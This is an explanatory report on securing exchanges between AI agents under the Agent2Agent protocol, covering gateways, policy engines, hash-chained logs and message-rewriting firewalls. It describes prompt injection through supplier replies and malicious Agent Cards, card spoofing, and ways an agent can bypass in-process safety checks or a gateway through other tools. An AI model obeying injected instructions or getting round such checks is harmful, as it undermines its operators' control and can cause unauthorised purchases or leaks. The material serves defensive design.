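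Akka allows a compromise in which a workflow fixes the main stages and agents coordinate freely within one of them. The bracket buyer could let a team of agents discuss which bracket to buy, then have the workflow validate their proposal before the order agent sees it. The budget check would work as before, but the saved steps would contain only the proposal, so the operator would have to log the discussion separately.

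## The Agent2Agent protocol between organisations

A supervising workflow is easiest to build when one company owns all the agents in it. The bracket buyer can write a program that calls its own quote agent and order agent, but can't include the supplier's sales agent, because the supplier will not hand over the agent's code, pricing rules or customer records. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one company's agent give work to another company's agent without access to that agent's internals.

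A2A defines the messages, but the companies decide how to route them. Two agents can exchange messages directly or through an intermediary that handles every one. Adopting the standard therefore doesn't determine whether anyone can check or stop a request.

### Supporters and users

Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for developers, the stable version 1.0 came out on 12 March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, on 17 August.

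Support for A2A is much better documented than its use. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project's announcement of the move, claims the backing of over 150 organisations and reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. It also lists cloud providers that have built A2A into their products, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but does not give the number of customers who use it or of tasks that pass between companies. Most of the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had not deliberately connected their agents, which suggests that use between companies is still uncommon. The best evidence of use comes from individual accounts, such as one by the data company Eon.

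### A request for a quote in A2A

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the asking side the client and the answering side the server. In the bracket purchase, the buyer's purchasing agent is the client and the supplier's sales agent is the server.

The supplier first publishes an Agent Card, a file that names the agent, describes its skills and gives its address and accepted authentication methods. Clients usually look for the card at a fixed location on the supplier's domain, but they can also get it from a catalogue. An agent may give authenticated clients a fuller card, so the supplier could hide its discount skills from the public.

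The purchasing agent then sends a message made up of parts. Each part contains exactly one of four things: text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The agent might ask for 400 steel brackets in a text part and give the quantity and delivery date in a data part.

The sales agent can answer a simple question with a single message. For a quote, it would more likely open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and state. The state starts as "submitted" and changes to "working". If the agent needs to know whether the buyer wants zinc-plated or stainless steel, it changes the state to "input required" and asks. The purchasing agent answers in a new message with the same task identifier, and the work continues.

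The sales agent delivers the quote as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task, and marks the task completed. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected, or pause because it needs authorisation. A ninth state, unspecified, is for tasks whose condition is unknown. A finished task accepts no further messages, so the order for the brackets opens a new task. The purchasing agent can link the two tasks by using the same context identifier, which groups related tasks, and by citing the quote's task in its order.

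The buyer's agent can follow the work in several ways. It can poll, asking for the task's state from time to time. It can open a stream, a connection on which the server sends each change as it happens. For longer jobs, it can register a webhook, an address to which the server sends push notifications, so neither side has to keep a connection open.

None of these is a complete record of the conversation. A client that loses its stream and reconnects may miss status messages, and the specification warns that messages are not a reliable way to deliver critical information. The server must attempt each push notification at least once and may send duplicates. Duplicate messages from the client are more dangerous because they can repeat an order. A server may use message identifiers to recognise the repeat, but A2A does not require it to, so a careless retry could still buy 800 brackets.

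Long tasks also cause trouble for intermediaries. By default, the client's first call stays open until the task ends or needs something from the client. Ghumare suspects this setting when calls time out at a gateway, and advises clients to request an immediate reply for slow tasks.

### What an intermediary could read

A2A requires encryption in production, so a machine that merely forwards the encrypted traffic can't read the messages. An intermediary can read them if each company's encrypted connection ends at the intermediary instead of at the other company. It would then see the following fields:

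| Field | Set by | What it tells the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Client | Which account is calling |
| Message identifier | Sender | Whether this message is a repeat |
| Role | Sender | Whether the client or the server wrote the message |
| Context identifier | Usually the server | Which tasks belong together |
| Task identifier | Server | Which piece of work the message concerns |
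| Referenced tasks | Sender | Which quote an order relies on |
| Parts | Sender | The text, data and files, or links to files |
| Task state, often with a time | Server | Whether work is under way, paused or finished |
| Artifact | Server | The quote itself |
| Metadata | Either side | Anything the companies have agreed to add |

These fields are enough for most of the checks described earlier. A policy check can use the credentials and the address. A budget check needs the order's value, which the intermediary can read reliably only if the companies agree to put it in a data part.

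Some of the exchange can still bypass an intermediary placed in front of the supplier's address. When a part contains a link to a technical drawing, only the link passes through the intermediary, and the recipient fetches the drawing from elsewhere. Push notifications, which can contain the whole quote, travel on a separate connection from the supplier to the buyer's webhook, so the buyer must route the webhook through the intermediary too. The buyer's request also contains the credentials the supplier will use to send these notifications, so an audit log of full messages would store a working secret.

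### Required, recommended and left open

Under A2A, the server must authenticate every request, and the client should check the server's certificate before sending anything. The client gets its credentials outside the protocol. They might belong to a single agent or to all of a company's software. A supplier that receives an order for brackets can't tell from a valid login which employee wanted them.

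A2A leaves the companies much more to decide about authorisation. The server must refuse a client that lacks the necessary permission and must list only tasks that the client is allowed to see. The supplier decides which permission a request needs, and can base that decision on the skill, action or data involved.

An agent may also discover partway through a task that it needs approval. Suppose the sales agent won't accept an order above €3,000 without confirmation from the buyer. It moves the task to the state "authorisation required" and explains what it needs. If the purchasing agent is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain to someone who can decide.

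AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification leaves open what the resulting permission covers and how long it lasts. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that the pause does not in itself authorise anything, and that a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. The companies still have to agree on what an approval allows, such as a specific order at a set price until Friday.

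Ghumare also advises sending the credential over a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read it if it were sent with the messages. An intermediary could read it too. If the companies follow this advice, the intermediary's log will show that the task stopped for authorisation and later resumed, but it may not show who approved it.

Signatures on Agent Cards are optional. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the gateway vendor API7, clients should verify a signature when there is one, but each operator decides which signers to trust and what to do when a key is revoked. An attacker can copy the supplier's card and change only the address, so that the buyer's requests go to the attacker. The change would invalidate the supplier's signature, but the attacker can remove that signature or sign the card with another key. The buyer is protected only if it requires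 a signature from a signer it already trusts.

A legitimate intermediary, like this attacker, may need to replace the supplier's address on a signed card with its own, but the supplier's signature then no longer matches. The supplier can avoid this by putting the intermediary's address on the card before signing. A2A allows this, and an optional routing field lets one address serve several agents. The supplier's agent should then refuse requests that don't come through the intermediary.

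A signature also does not show that the text on a card is safe, because a supplier could itself sign a card containing malicious instructions. Ghumare describes cards with such instructions in their skill descriptions or example requests, which the buyer's model reads when it chooses an agent.

Record-keeping is mostly up to each operator. The specification recommends that servers log system errors, and it gives each task an optional message history. The answering agent decides which messages go into that history and may leave out any that came before the task. A server may also delete old tasks, so the buyer should keep its own copy of what it sent and received.

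### One purchase in two logs

Suppose a production planner asks an internal assistant for brackets, and the assistant passes the request to the purchasing agent. The supplier's sales agent asks which steel the buyer wants, the purchasing agent answers "stainless", and the supplier delivers 400 stainless brackets. The buyer's managers then complain that nobody authorised the more expensive steel.

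The supplier's log shows that a client with valid credentials chose stainless steel, but it can't show whether the planner asked for it or the purchasing agent made it up. In either case, the A2A message would have the role "user", which means only that it came from the client's side. The log also lacks the planner's name and the purchasing agent's spending limit, unless the buyer chose to send them.

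The buyer's log may contain the planner's request and the limit, but it can't show what the sales agent did between receiving the request and asking about the steel. The agent may have checked the stock and found no zinc-plated brackets, or followed an instruction to steer customers towards more expensive products. A2A is designed to hide this so that companies can work together without revealing their agents' plans, memory or tools.

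An investigator can use the identifiers in the messages to join the two companies' logs. The purchasing agent creates the first message's identifier before any task exists, and both companies can record it. The supplier's server then creates the task identifier and returns it, so the buyer's log can pair it with the message identifier. The task identifier links the replies, state changes and artifact. The context identifier links the quote to the order, which may also cite the quote's task. Ghumare recommends labelling trace records with the task and context identifiers from the start, because each layer of such a system otherwise keeps separate records.

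Joining the logs is harder when the supplier's agent contacts another company. If it asks a steel mill's agent for a price over A2A, the mill's server creates a new task identifier, and the supplier may be the only company that knows the two tasks are related. In a longer chain, each company in the middle holds the link between its exchanges with the companies on either side. If a company in the middle deletes its log or refuses to share it, an investigator may be unable to follow the purchase past that point.

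The order of events can also be uncertain. Task states can have a timestamp, but A2A messages have no time field, so an investigator has to rely on the times that each company's software recorded for them. Each company controls its own log and has an interest in the dispute.

An intermediary can remove some of this uncertainty by keeping a third record, timestamped by a single clock. That record could show that the purchasing agent sent "stainless" before the supplier issued the quote. The gateways and relay servers described in later sections keep such records, but their records of ordinary A2A traffic would not include what the planner originally asked for or what the supplier's agent did internally.

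### Eon's additions

Eon, a cloud data platform company, found the same gaps in practice. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, by Rachel Neriya Schifter, describes how Eon built Buzz, an assistant that answers questions about a customer's cloud systems, sales records and support tickets. A central agent passes each question to a specialist agent. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the central agent, so an ordinary function call is enough to reach them.

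Eon moved to A2A for the specialist agents that could not stay within Buzz. One holds credentials for production systems that Buzz should not have, and another maintains the definitions needed to interpret the company's data. Eon could have written a private interface for each of these two agents, but not for the agents that customers may want to add, whose code it will never see. With A2A, a customer's administrator enters an address and credentials, Buzz reads the Agent Card, and the next question can go to the new agent. Buzz decides when to call the agent from the skill descriptions and examples on the card. This is convenient, but an attacker could exploit it with a malicious card.

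The first gap was the identity of the person asking. At Eon's customers, "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions, so the answer depends on who is asking. Without the person's identity, the remote agent would answer as a service account. Eon put the user and session into the context identifier. The remote agent extracts them and reads the data catalogue with that user's access token.

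This works because Eon controls both the client and the server. The specification advises clients not to supply their own context identifier unless they know how the server will process it, and a server may reject it. The sender could put any name in that field, so the supplier of brackets would have no reason to believe it without a token or a signature. The buyer also might not want to reveal its planner's name. In its account, Eon asks for a standard place in the protocol to identify the person making the request.

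Eon found a bigger gap in provenance, the information about where an answer came from. Its example is the statement that 41,203 tasks succeeded last week. A colleague who receives only that sentence can't check it without knowing at least which data the agent used and what it counted as a success. Eon wrote an A2A extension that sends a package of data context with the text answer.

Extensions are a reasonable way to fill such gaps, but both sides have to support them. If a client asks for an extension that the server doesn't know, the server should normally ignore the extension and process the rest of the request. The buyer could therefore ask for provenance and receive a quote without it. A server can mark an extension as required on its card and must then reject clients that don't support it.

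Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because Buzz can learn about new agents while it is running. Eon's account is good evidence that the protocol works in production and that these gaps matter, but weaker evidence about exchange between companies, since two of the three cases involve Eon's own agents. Eon was still using version 0.3 in August 2026, but says version 1.0 has no standard field for the asker either.

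### A regulator and an applicant

Companies that exchange work regularly can agree on stricter rules and build them on top of A2A. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules for licensing nuclear reactors in the United States. One agent represents the licence applicant and another represents the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Today the NRC sends formal requests for additional information, and each round typically takes 60 to 90 days.

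Under the proposal, the agents may communicate only through a shared host that routes their messages and stores them in a signed record that parties can add to but not change. Each message has a fixed type, such as an information request or a formal notification, and a label that determines who may read it. The context identifier is the official case number. This resembles Eon's solution, except that both parties agree on the meaning in advance.

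Ordinary A2A allows plain-text messages and doesn't require artifacts to have a cryptographic hash. Dave and colleagues describe typed messages and tamper-evident artifacts as part of A2A itself, but their own rules add these features. A router or auditor needs them to tell a casual question from a formal demand without interpreting prose.

People make the decisions that bind either side. An agent can draft a formal request, a submission or a safety report, but the task then stays in A2A's "authorisation required" state until a named official signs. Routine questions and answers need no signature, but authorised reviewers can watch them live and step in at any point.

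Dave and colleagues built a pilot and ran it on a mock review of software that detects faults in a sodium purification system. The regulator's agent asked about the false-alarm settings and then about detection times, and the applicant's agent answered both questions. The two rounds took less than two minutes. In a second exchange, the applicant's agent disclosed that the formal test reports were incomplete and that the preliminary results had not been through an independent quality review. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal request, and the demonstration ended after a reviewer checked the request and it was issued.

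In the second exchange, the applicant sent two replies marked proprietary before the human checkpoint, and one contained the admission that led to the formal request. The proposal requires a responsible officer to sign off before an agent submits proprietary design data, but the published exchange shows no pause before either reply. The whole exchange was recorded, and a reviewer on the applicant's side could in principle have intervened if one had been watching during those minutes.

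Dave and colleagues estimate savings with a model of a review that involves 4,000 formal questions, costs $89 million and takes 42 months. In their middle scenario, the cost falls to about $64 million when agents work separately inside each organisation and to about $28 million when they share the protocol. The pilot did not measure savings on a real licence.

Much of this $36 million difference comes from the assumed automation rates. In the model, agents sharing the protocol automate 72% of the work on complex questions, while separate agents automate 40% of the internal work. If both had the same rates as the connected agents, the separate agents' cost would fall to about $43 million and the difference to about $15 million. Complex questions also account for 80% of the projected savings, but the exchange that the pilot completed without human help concerned simple facts. Only 12% of questions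 in the model are classed as routine.

The 15-month estimate includes six months of preparation and 266 days of review, set by the most novel questions. Reviewers who clear three drafts a day need 84 days for the 252 questions that agents can handle in parallel. The remaining questions depend on each other and go through six rounds, each with seven days of human review, which adds 42 days. People therefore spend 126 of the 266 days reading drafts, and faster messages between the agents would not shorten that time.

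## Gateways that check each call and keep a tamper-evident log

A2A leaves each company to decide what its agents may send and what to record. A gateway enforces those decisions at the edge of the company's network, where it authenticates the calling agent, checks the call, routes it and logs the result. The purchasing agent can write any request, but the request leaves the company only if the gateway forwards it.

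Several vendors sell gateways for A2A traffic. MuleSoft's *Securing Agent Interactions with Omni Gateway* describes policies that authenticate agents, rewrite the addresses on Agent Cards and log or block sensitive information in messages. Product pages like this one list features but give no measurements, so most of the evidence on safety and speed comes from research prototypes.

### A call through Google's Agent Gateway

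Suppose the purchasing agent runs on Google Cloud and sends its request for 400 brackets to the supplier's sales agent. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway intercepts the call and identifies the sender. Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, so the gateway can tell the purchasing agent from the agent that books meeting rooms.

An access service then looks for a policy that lets this agent reach this destination. The company can also set a boundary for an agent, which lists the only resources it may ever reach. Next, the gateway looks up the destination in a registry of approved agents and tools. A company can allow an unregistered address only through a policy that names it. If no policy matches, the gateway refuses the call.

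A call that passes may also go through optional content checks. Model Armor, Google's content filter, looks for prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. Semantic governance policies are rules in plain language, for example against unsafe combinations of tools. A company can also leave the decision to another vendor's authorisation system. If the call passes every check, the gateway forwards it. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes such a setup for a mortgage assistant, where one extension checks the agent's permission for each tool and another screens its prompts and responses.

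The gateway carries A2A messages but can extract details such as the tool's name only from MCP calls. Its access policies can therefore let the purchasing agent reach the supplier, but they can't allow a quote request while refusing an order. The buyer would need one of the optional checks for that.

Incoming calls get fewer checks than outgoing ones. If the supplier also used Agent Gateway, the registry and access policies would not apply to the buyer's incoming request. The supplier could screen the request with Model Armor or semantic governance policies, but not with both on the same gateway.

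An Agent Gateway log entry contains the time, the decision, details of the web request and the matching registry entry, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway*. For MCP calls, it also includes the tool's name. Model Armor keeps separate logs, so an investigator may need both to learn why a call failed. The guide mentions no hash chain or other tamper evidence. It also describes traces, which follow a request from one service to the next. Traces can't replace the log because the guide recommends recording only 1% or 0.1% of requests on busy systems.

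Operators can run the gateway in a dry-run mode, which logs the calls it would have blocked but lets them through. This is a sensible way to test a new rule, though the violations logged during the test will have actually taken place.

### Omega and the untrusted cloud

A company that uses Agent Gateway has to trust Google. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system for companies that do not want to trust the cloud provider. The threat model assumes an attacker who controls the provider's operating system, network and storage. This attacker can read unprotected memory, delay agents, and replay or forge messages.

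Omega runs the agents in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the provider can't read it. It extends the same protection to the graphics processor that runs the language model. It does not cover physical attacks, denial of service or side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. Omega also takes a fingerprint of each agent, model and tool before using it, but does not defend against any that an attacker compromises later.

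The software inside the machine has three levels of privilege. A small monitor has the most, the orchestrator that manages the agents has less, and the agents have the least. Agents have no direct network access, so they must ask the orchestrator to send messages. The orchestrator checks the destination, the function being called and its arguments against the policy, then either forwards the message or returns an error. It logs the call and the decision.

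When the task ends, the user receives the result, the relevant part of the log and an attestation report. The report ties the result to the software, model and policy that produced it, and the user can verify the report against the processor's certificate. Omega's rules can match patterns in text, but it does not screen content with a model. Bodea and colleagues suggest adding a separate guardrail for any screening beyond pattern matching.

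Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with five kinds of attack on tool calls. Each attack put malicious text in the agent's context to try to make it email out secret keys, buy two guitars instead of one, read a forbidden file, reveal a user's credentials or increase a bank transfer. The policies reduced the success rate from 90% to 100%, depending on the attack, to zero. For the bank transfer, however, the policy only asked the user to confirm, so the result depends on the user noticing the wrong amount. The researchers also wrote both the attacks and the policies, so the test shows that fixed rules work against anticipated attacks.

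The policies prevented harm better than they restored normal work. With the largest of three models, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of the prompts when its context was clean and for 71.2% when the context contained malicious text. Policies raised the 71.2% to 81%, because the model could try something else after a refusal returned an error message. With the smallest model, the agent made the correct call for 76% of the prompts with a clean context, 18.3% with malicious text, and 27.3% with malicious text and policies.

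A policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the 1.67 seconds that the model needed to answer. Each turn of the agent's work took 36% longer than in ordinary containers, which are lighter and can use the graphics processor without its confidential mode. The prototype did not yet have the privilege levels, which Bodea and colleagues estimate would add at most 0.03% to the running time. Nobody has yet attacked the barrier between the agents and the policy engine in a working system.

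### One rule and three messages

Omega's policies combine conditions on the destination, the function, its arguments and the number of earlier calls. In plain pseudocode, a rule for the bracket buyer might be:

```
ALLOW the message if
    sender is the purchasing agent
    and recipient is an approved supplier
    and action is "request quote"
    and quantity is at most 1,000
    and fewer than 5 requests have gone out in this task
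OTHERWISE REFUSE
```

The purchasing agent asks an approved supplier for a quote on 400 brackets, after two earlier requests in the same task. All five conditions hold, so the gateway forwards the message and logs it as allowed.

The supplier's reply contains a hidden instruction to buy at once, and the purchasing agent obeys by sending the supplier a message with the action "place order" and the quantity 400. Four of the conditions hold, but the condition on the action fails, so the gateway refuses the message, returns an error and logs the failed condition. If the buyer wanted to allow some orders, it could use a condition in Omega's language that prompts the user for permission.

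A third message asks for a quote on 400 brackets and adds in a note that the buyer would pay up to nine euros each. It passes because the rule does not cover free text, a gap it shares with the budget checks of the early agent systems. A pattern that matches the word "euros" would still miss "nine apiece". Catching that phrase requires a check that can interpret the sentence.

### Rules out of the agent's reach

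Many safety checks for agents are software libraries that run inside the agent's own process. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows three ways to bypass them in a few lines of code. The agent's code can skip loading the library, replace the checking function with one that approves everything, or change the verdict from "deny" to "allow" before it takes effect. All three work because the agent's code has the same privileges as the code that checks it, and none exploits a flaw in the library.

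Omega avoids this by running the policy engine in the orchestrator, where agents can neither modify nor inspect it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) goes further and puts the gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. An agent compromised by prompt injection then can't rewrite its permissions, even if it controls everything on its own machine.

An agent can bypass the gateway's rules if it has another way to act. Kodathala connected the gateway to two common agent programs and left their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Kodathala therefore supplies a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if such tools are on. For stronger protection, the operator can isolate the agent or keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, which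 is similar to how operators prevent a reference monitor from being bypassed.

aiAuthZ also ties each call to a person. The user signs every message, and the gateway accepts each signature only once and, by default, within five minutes. A tool call must cite the user's latest verified message. A web page can claim that the owner has approved a payment, but the claim has no effect because it lacks the owner's signature. Kodathala reconstructed nine incidents from an earlier study of attacks on agents. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked the arguments of a call but not the person behind it blocked four.

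Signatures don't help when malicious text misdirects an agent working for a legitimate user, since the call then has that user's authority. Only the rules on arguments can block it. In a banking test, a list of known payees blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. A bracket buyer with a list of approved suppliers would have the same problem when a new supplier offered a better price.

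### The cost of a model's judgement

Son's gateway uses both fixed rules and a language model, so their speeds can be compared directly. It is part of an experimental operating system and checks each MCP call in six layers. Five layers apply fixed rules on format, permissions, frequency, known attack patterns and general policy. Together with the log entry, they take 11.3 microseconds. The sixth uses a language model to judge whether the call is dangerous and reads the answer from the probabilities of a single word. This takes 332 to 556 milliseconds, depending on the model, or roughly 29,000 to 49,000 times as long.

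Son timed the rules on the experimental system and the model on a conventional one. On the experimental system, the model took about 2.6 seconds per check, partly because that system processes the prompt one token at a time. Omega's fixed-rule check takes about 3,500 times as long as Son's, possibly because Omega translates its policies for a general-purpose engine, but it is still at least eight times faster than the quickest of Son's model checks.

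At 358 milliseconds per check, one copy of the model can handle about 2.8 calls a second. Ten agents that each send one message a minute would keep it busy for less than four minutes an hour. A hundred agents that each send one message a second would need 36 copies.

Adding the model helps the gateway catch many more dangerous calls. Son assembled 101 calls and labelled 37 of them dangerous. The full gateway caught 30 of these, compared with 10 without the model. For instance, the model flagged a command that would overwrite a whole disk with zeros, although the command matched no known attack pattern. It missed one that would have hidden every file in a website's folder by renaming it. The full gateway also blocked 9 of the 64 harmless calls. Because one person wrote and labelled this small test set, the size of the gain is uncertain.

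A model is less useful for judging whether a sender has the authority to make a request. A safety classifier that Kodathala tried flagged only four of eight attacks, because the others were ordinary requests from the wrong person. An order for brackets, for example, looks harmless whoever sends it. Fixed rules should therefore run first, because they take little compute and can check the sender's identity. The model can then examine the messages that pass.

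The operator must also decide what to do when the model is uncertain. Son's gateway refuses a call only if the model classifies it as dangerous with more than 90% confidence. Between 70% and 90%, the gateway delivers the call and logs a warning, which helps only if someone reads it in time. If the model is unavailable, the gateway refuses every call, which is safer but means that a model crash would stop all purchasing.

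### Chaining the entries

A log is weak evidence in a dispute if the company that keeps it could have edited it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It relies on hashes, the short fingerprints that the Rutgers controllers used to compare their laws. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different inputs that give the same value. The hash of each log entry also covers the hash before it:

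h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here H is the hash function, e_i is the i-th entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h_0 is a fixed starting value.

A toy function shows the effect with numbers small enough to check by hand. Let h_i be the last three digits of 31 × h_(i−1) + e_i, starting from h_0 = 0. The log has three entries: a request for 400 brackets, a quote of 850 cents each, and an order for 400. To dispute the invoice, the buyer later changes the quote to 800 cents.

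| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2. Quote | 850 | 250 | 200 |
| 3. Order | 400 | 150 | 600 |

If the buyer changes only the entry, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 200 where the log has 250. If the buyer also replaces 250 with 200, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the recomputed hash is 600 and the log has 150. But the buyer can also replace 150 with 600, and the chain then passes every check. A real hash function does not prevent this, because an operator who controls the whole log can recompute a million hashes in seconds.

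The change is detectable only if someone else holds the original final hash. If the buyer had sent that hash, 150, to the supplier with the order, the supplier could now show that the log no longer matches it. aiAuthZ lets operators retrieve the latest hash and deposit it in outside storage that accepts additions but no changes. Kodathala acknowledges that without this step, a person with full access to the database could rewrite the whole log unnoticed. The deposited hash also makes it possible to detect an operator deleting entries from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. An operator who deposits a hash every hour can still rewrite the entries made since the last deposit.

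Son adds a secret key to the hash function, so an intruder without the key can't rebuild the chain, although the operator still can. Son's system also starts a new chain whenever the machine restarts, and nothing links it to the old one. Omega prepares the entries in protected memory and encrypts and numbers them before they reach the provider's storage, so the provider can't alter them or substitute an older copy of the log without detection. This makes an outside copy of the hash less important, but only if the processor and Omega's own software work as designed.

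None of these methods ensures that the entries are true. In the dispute over stainless steel, the gateway would have recorded the purchasing agent's answer accurately even if the agent had made it up. A faulty gateway could log a delivered message as refused, and a dishonest operator could enter a false price from the start. In aiAuthZ, the user and the gateway share the key that signs the user's messages, so the gateway could forge an approval. Kodathala notes that the gateway's records would not convince an outsider who distrusts the operator. A private key that only the user holds would solve this, but checks would be slower and the keys would take more work to manage.

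A chain does not show that the log is complete either. Numbered entries reveal deletions, but not messages that were never logged. Son listed 59 routes by which agents could reach the rest of the system and found six that led to resources without passing through the gateway. Two of those six were the system's functions for sending and receiving messages.

### One entry among a million

Suppose a buyer's log has 1,048,576 entries, and a supplier wants proof that the supplier's quote is among them. With a hash chain, the buyer would have to hand over every entry after the quote so that the supplier could recompute the final hash. There could be hundreds of thousands of these entries, and they would reveal other suppliers' prices.

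A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The buyer hashes each of the 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 values. Each further round halves the number, so a single value, the root, remains after 20 rounds.

If four entries have hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)). To prove that the third entry is in the log, the buyer supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The supplier hashes the entry to get c, hashes c with d, hashes the result with H(a ‖ b), and compares the outcome with the root. The proof needs one hash per round, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. It contains no other supplier's messages.

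The proof is reliable only if the supplier received the root before the dispute or from someone the buyer doesn't control, because the buyer can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. It can show that the log contains the quote, but not that the log has no second order.

### Private messages in the log

A gateway that stores every message in full retains the companies' secrets, and sometimes working passwords, long after delivery. A company may reasonably object that this is a large risk to take for evidence it may never need.

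One answer is to store less. The log fields that Google Cloud lists for its gateway describe the request and the decision, not the message text. Google also records only metadata about prompts and responses for deployed agents built with its development kit. Such a log can show that the purchasing agent contacted a supplier at 10:02, but not that it revealed the nine-euro limit.

Redaction removes only the sensitive parts of a message, such as account numbers. The gateway has to do this before it computes the entry's hash, since removing anything later would break the chain. It also has to recognise what is sensitive, and a pattern that finds account numbers won't find a price limit written in words.

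Encryption lets the operator keep the full text while limiting who can read it. aiAuthZ encrypts messages, tool arguments and results in its database, so a stolen copy of the database is unreadable. An intruder who takes over the gateway can still read everything, because the gateway holds the key.

Kodathala's gateway can erase old messages without breaking its hash chain, because the chain includes only a hash of each message. Deleting a whole entry would break every later link. After the retention period, the gateway instead erases the encrypted text, keeps the hash and the decision, and logs the erasure. An auditor can still see, for example, that the gateway allowed a message at 10:02.

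A hash can reveal a short, predictable message even after the gateway erases the text. If the message was "maximum price 9.00", anyone with the hash can try every plausible price until one matches. The gateway can prevent this by adding a random value to the message before hashing it and erasing that value together with the text. But the buyer can then no longer use the hash to confirm that the supplier's copy of the message matches the one the gateway logged.

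## Firewalls that rewrite messages between agents

A firewall that rewrites messages can deliver part of a message, while a gateway that can only allow or refuse messages must deliver all of it or none. If the supplier's reply contains a good price and a question the buyer shouldn't answer, the firewall can deliver the price and drop the question. It can also remove private details before the purchasing agent sees them, so they never enter a message or its log.

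In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) designed such firewalls for an assistant that acts for one person and deals with a company's agent, for example to plan a holiday. In their first version, one firewall converted incoming messages, another reduced the user's data, and a third checked the assistant's decisions. The latest version, from June 2026, has only the first two, in a stricter form. Both run on the user's side and protect only the user.

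### From free text to fields

The firewall for incoming messages, called the Language Converter, first uses a language model to turn the message into a set of fields and values. An ordinary program then compares them with a fixed list of fields allowed for the task. For travel, the list includes the room type, which must be one of a few options, the star rating, which must be a whole number from 1 to 5, and the price per night. The program deletes any field that is not on the list and any value of the wrong type.

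The second step is needed because the model in the first step reads an outsider's text, so prompt injection could deceive it. The second step ensures that even a deceived model can pass on only permitted fields and values. No list of permitted values could contain every hotel name, so the program replaces each name with a label such as "hotel_1" and restores the name in the assistant's reply. As a result, the assistant never reads text that the other side wrote.

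Suppose the bracket buyer uses a converter with fields for the product, finish, quantity, unit price, delivery date and whether the supplier needs a confirmation. The supplier sends this request:

"Please confirm one of two options. We can deliver 400 zinc-plated FM-20 brackets on 14 May at €8.50 each, or at €7.90 each if half of them can wait until June. Zinc-plated brackets may rust outdoors. Which other suppliers have sent you offers?"

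| Part of the request | What the purchasing agent receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm one of two options | confirmation needed: yes | The fact that there is a choice |
| 400 zinc-plated FM-20 brackets | product_1; quantity: 400; finish: zinc | The name, until the firewall restores it in the reply |
| €8.50 each on 14 May | unit price: 8.50; delivery: 14 May | Nothing |
| €7.90 each if half can wait | Nothing | A possible saving of €240 |
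| Warning about rust | Nothing | A reason to choose stainless steel |
| Question about other suppliers | Nothing | A question the buyer would not want to answer |

In the last row, the firewall works as intended, but the buyer also loses a discount and a useful warning. Similarly, in an example from Abdelnabi and colleagues, the converter removes a travel agent's request for the name of the user's employer, but also the information that one of the hotels has a spa.

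Rewriting also complicates record-keeping. If the supplier signed its message, the signature won't match the rewritten version, so the firewall has to check the signature before rewriting the message. The buyer's log should keep both versions. An auditor who saw only the original might think the purchasing agent had ignored the cheaper offer, and the rewritten message alone would not show that the supplier had made one.

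### Less data to give away

The second firewall, called Data Abstraction, sits between the assistant and the user's files. When the assistant looks something up, a separate language model rewrites the result before the assistant receives it. This model can pass on a detail unchanged, make it less precise or block it. In one example, a family's street address becomes "Paris area", and their names and ages become two adults and two children. Medical appointments on 10 and 12 June become two dates when the family is unavailable. The firewall passes on a child's or parent's food allergy, because a restaurant needs to know about it, and blocks passport details.

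This model receives only the data and the rules, not the other agent's messages, so the other agent can't persuade it to make an exception. The assistant can't reveal an address that it never received.

Withholding data from an agent is harder when the agent needs that data to bargain. If the firewall hides the nine-euro limit, the purchasing agent can't leak the figure, but it also can't tell whether €9.20 is acceptable. A workflow could compare each offer with the limit and return only yes or no, although an agent that asked about enough prices could work out the limit. The sample rules for travel let the assistant see the trip's budget. That helps a travel agent find a suitable hotel, but a supplier who knows what the buyer can spend has less reason to offer a lower price.

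Several vague details can also identify someone when combined. Imagine a region of two million households, of which one in 10 has two adults and two children, one in 200 has a certain allergy, and one in 100 needs wheelchair access. If these traits are independent, only 2,000,000 / (10 × 200 × 100) = 10 households have all three. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their firewall makes each detail less precise but does not calculate what the details reveal together.

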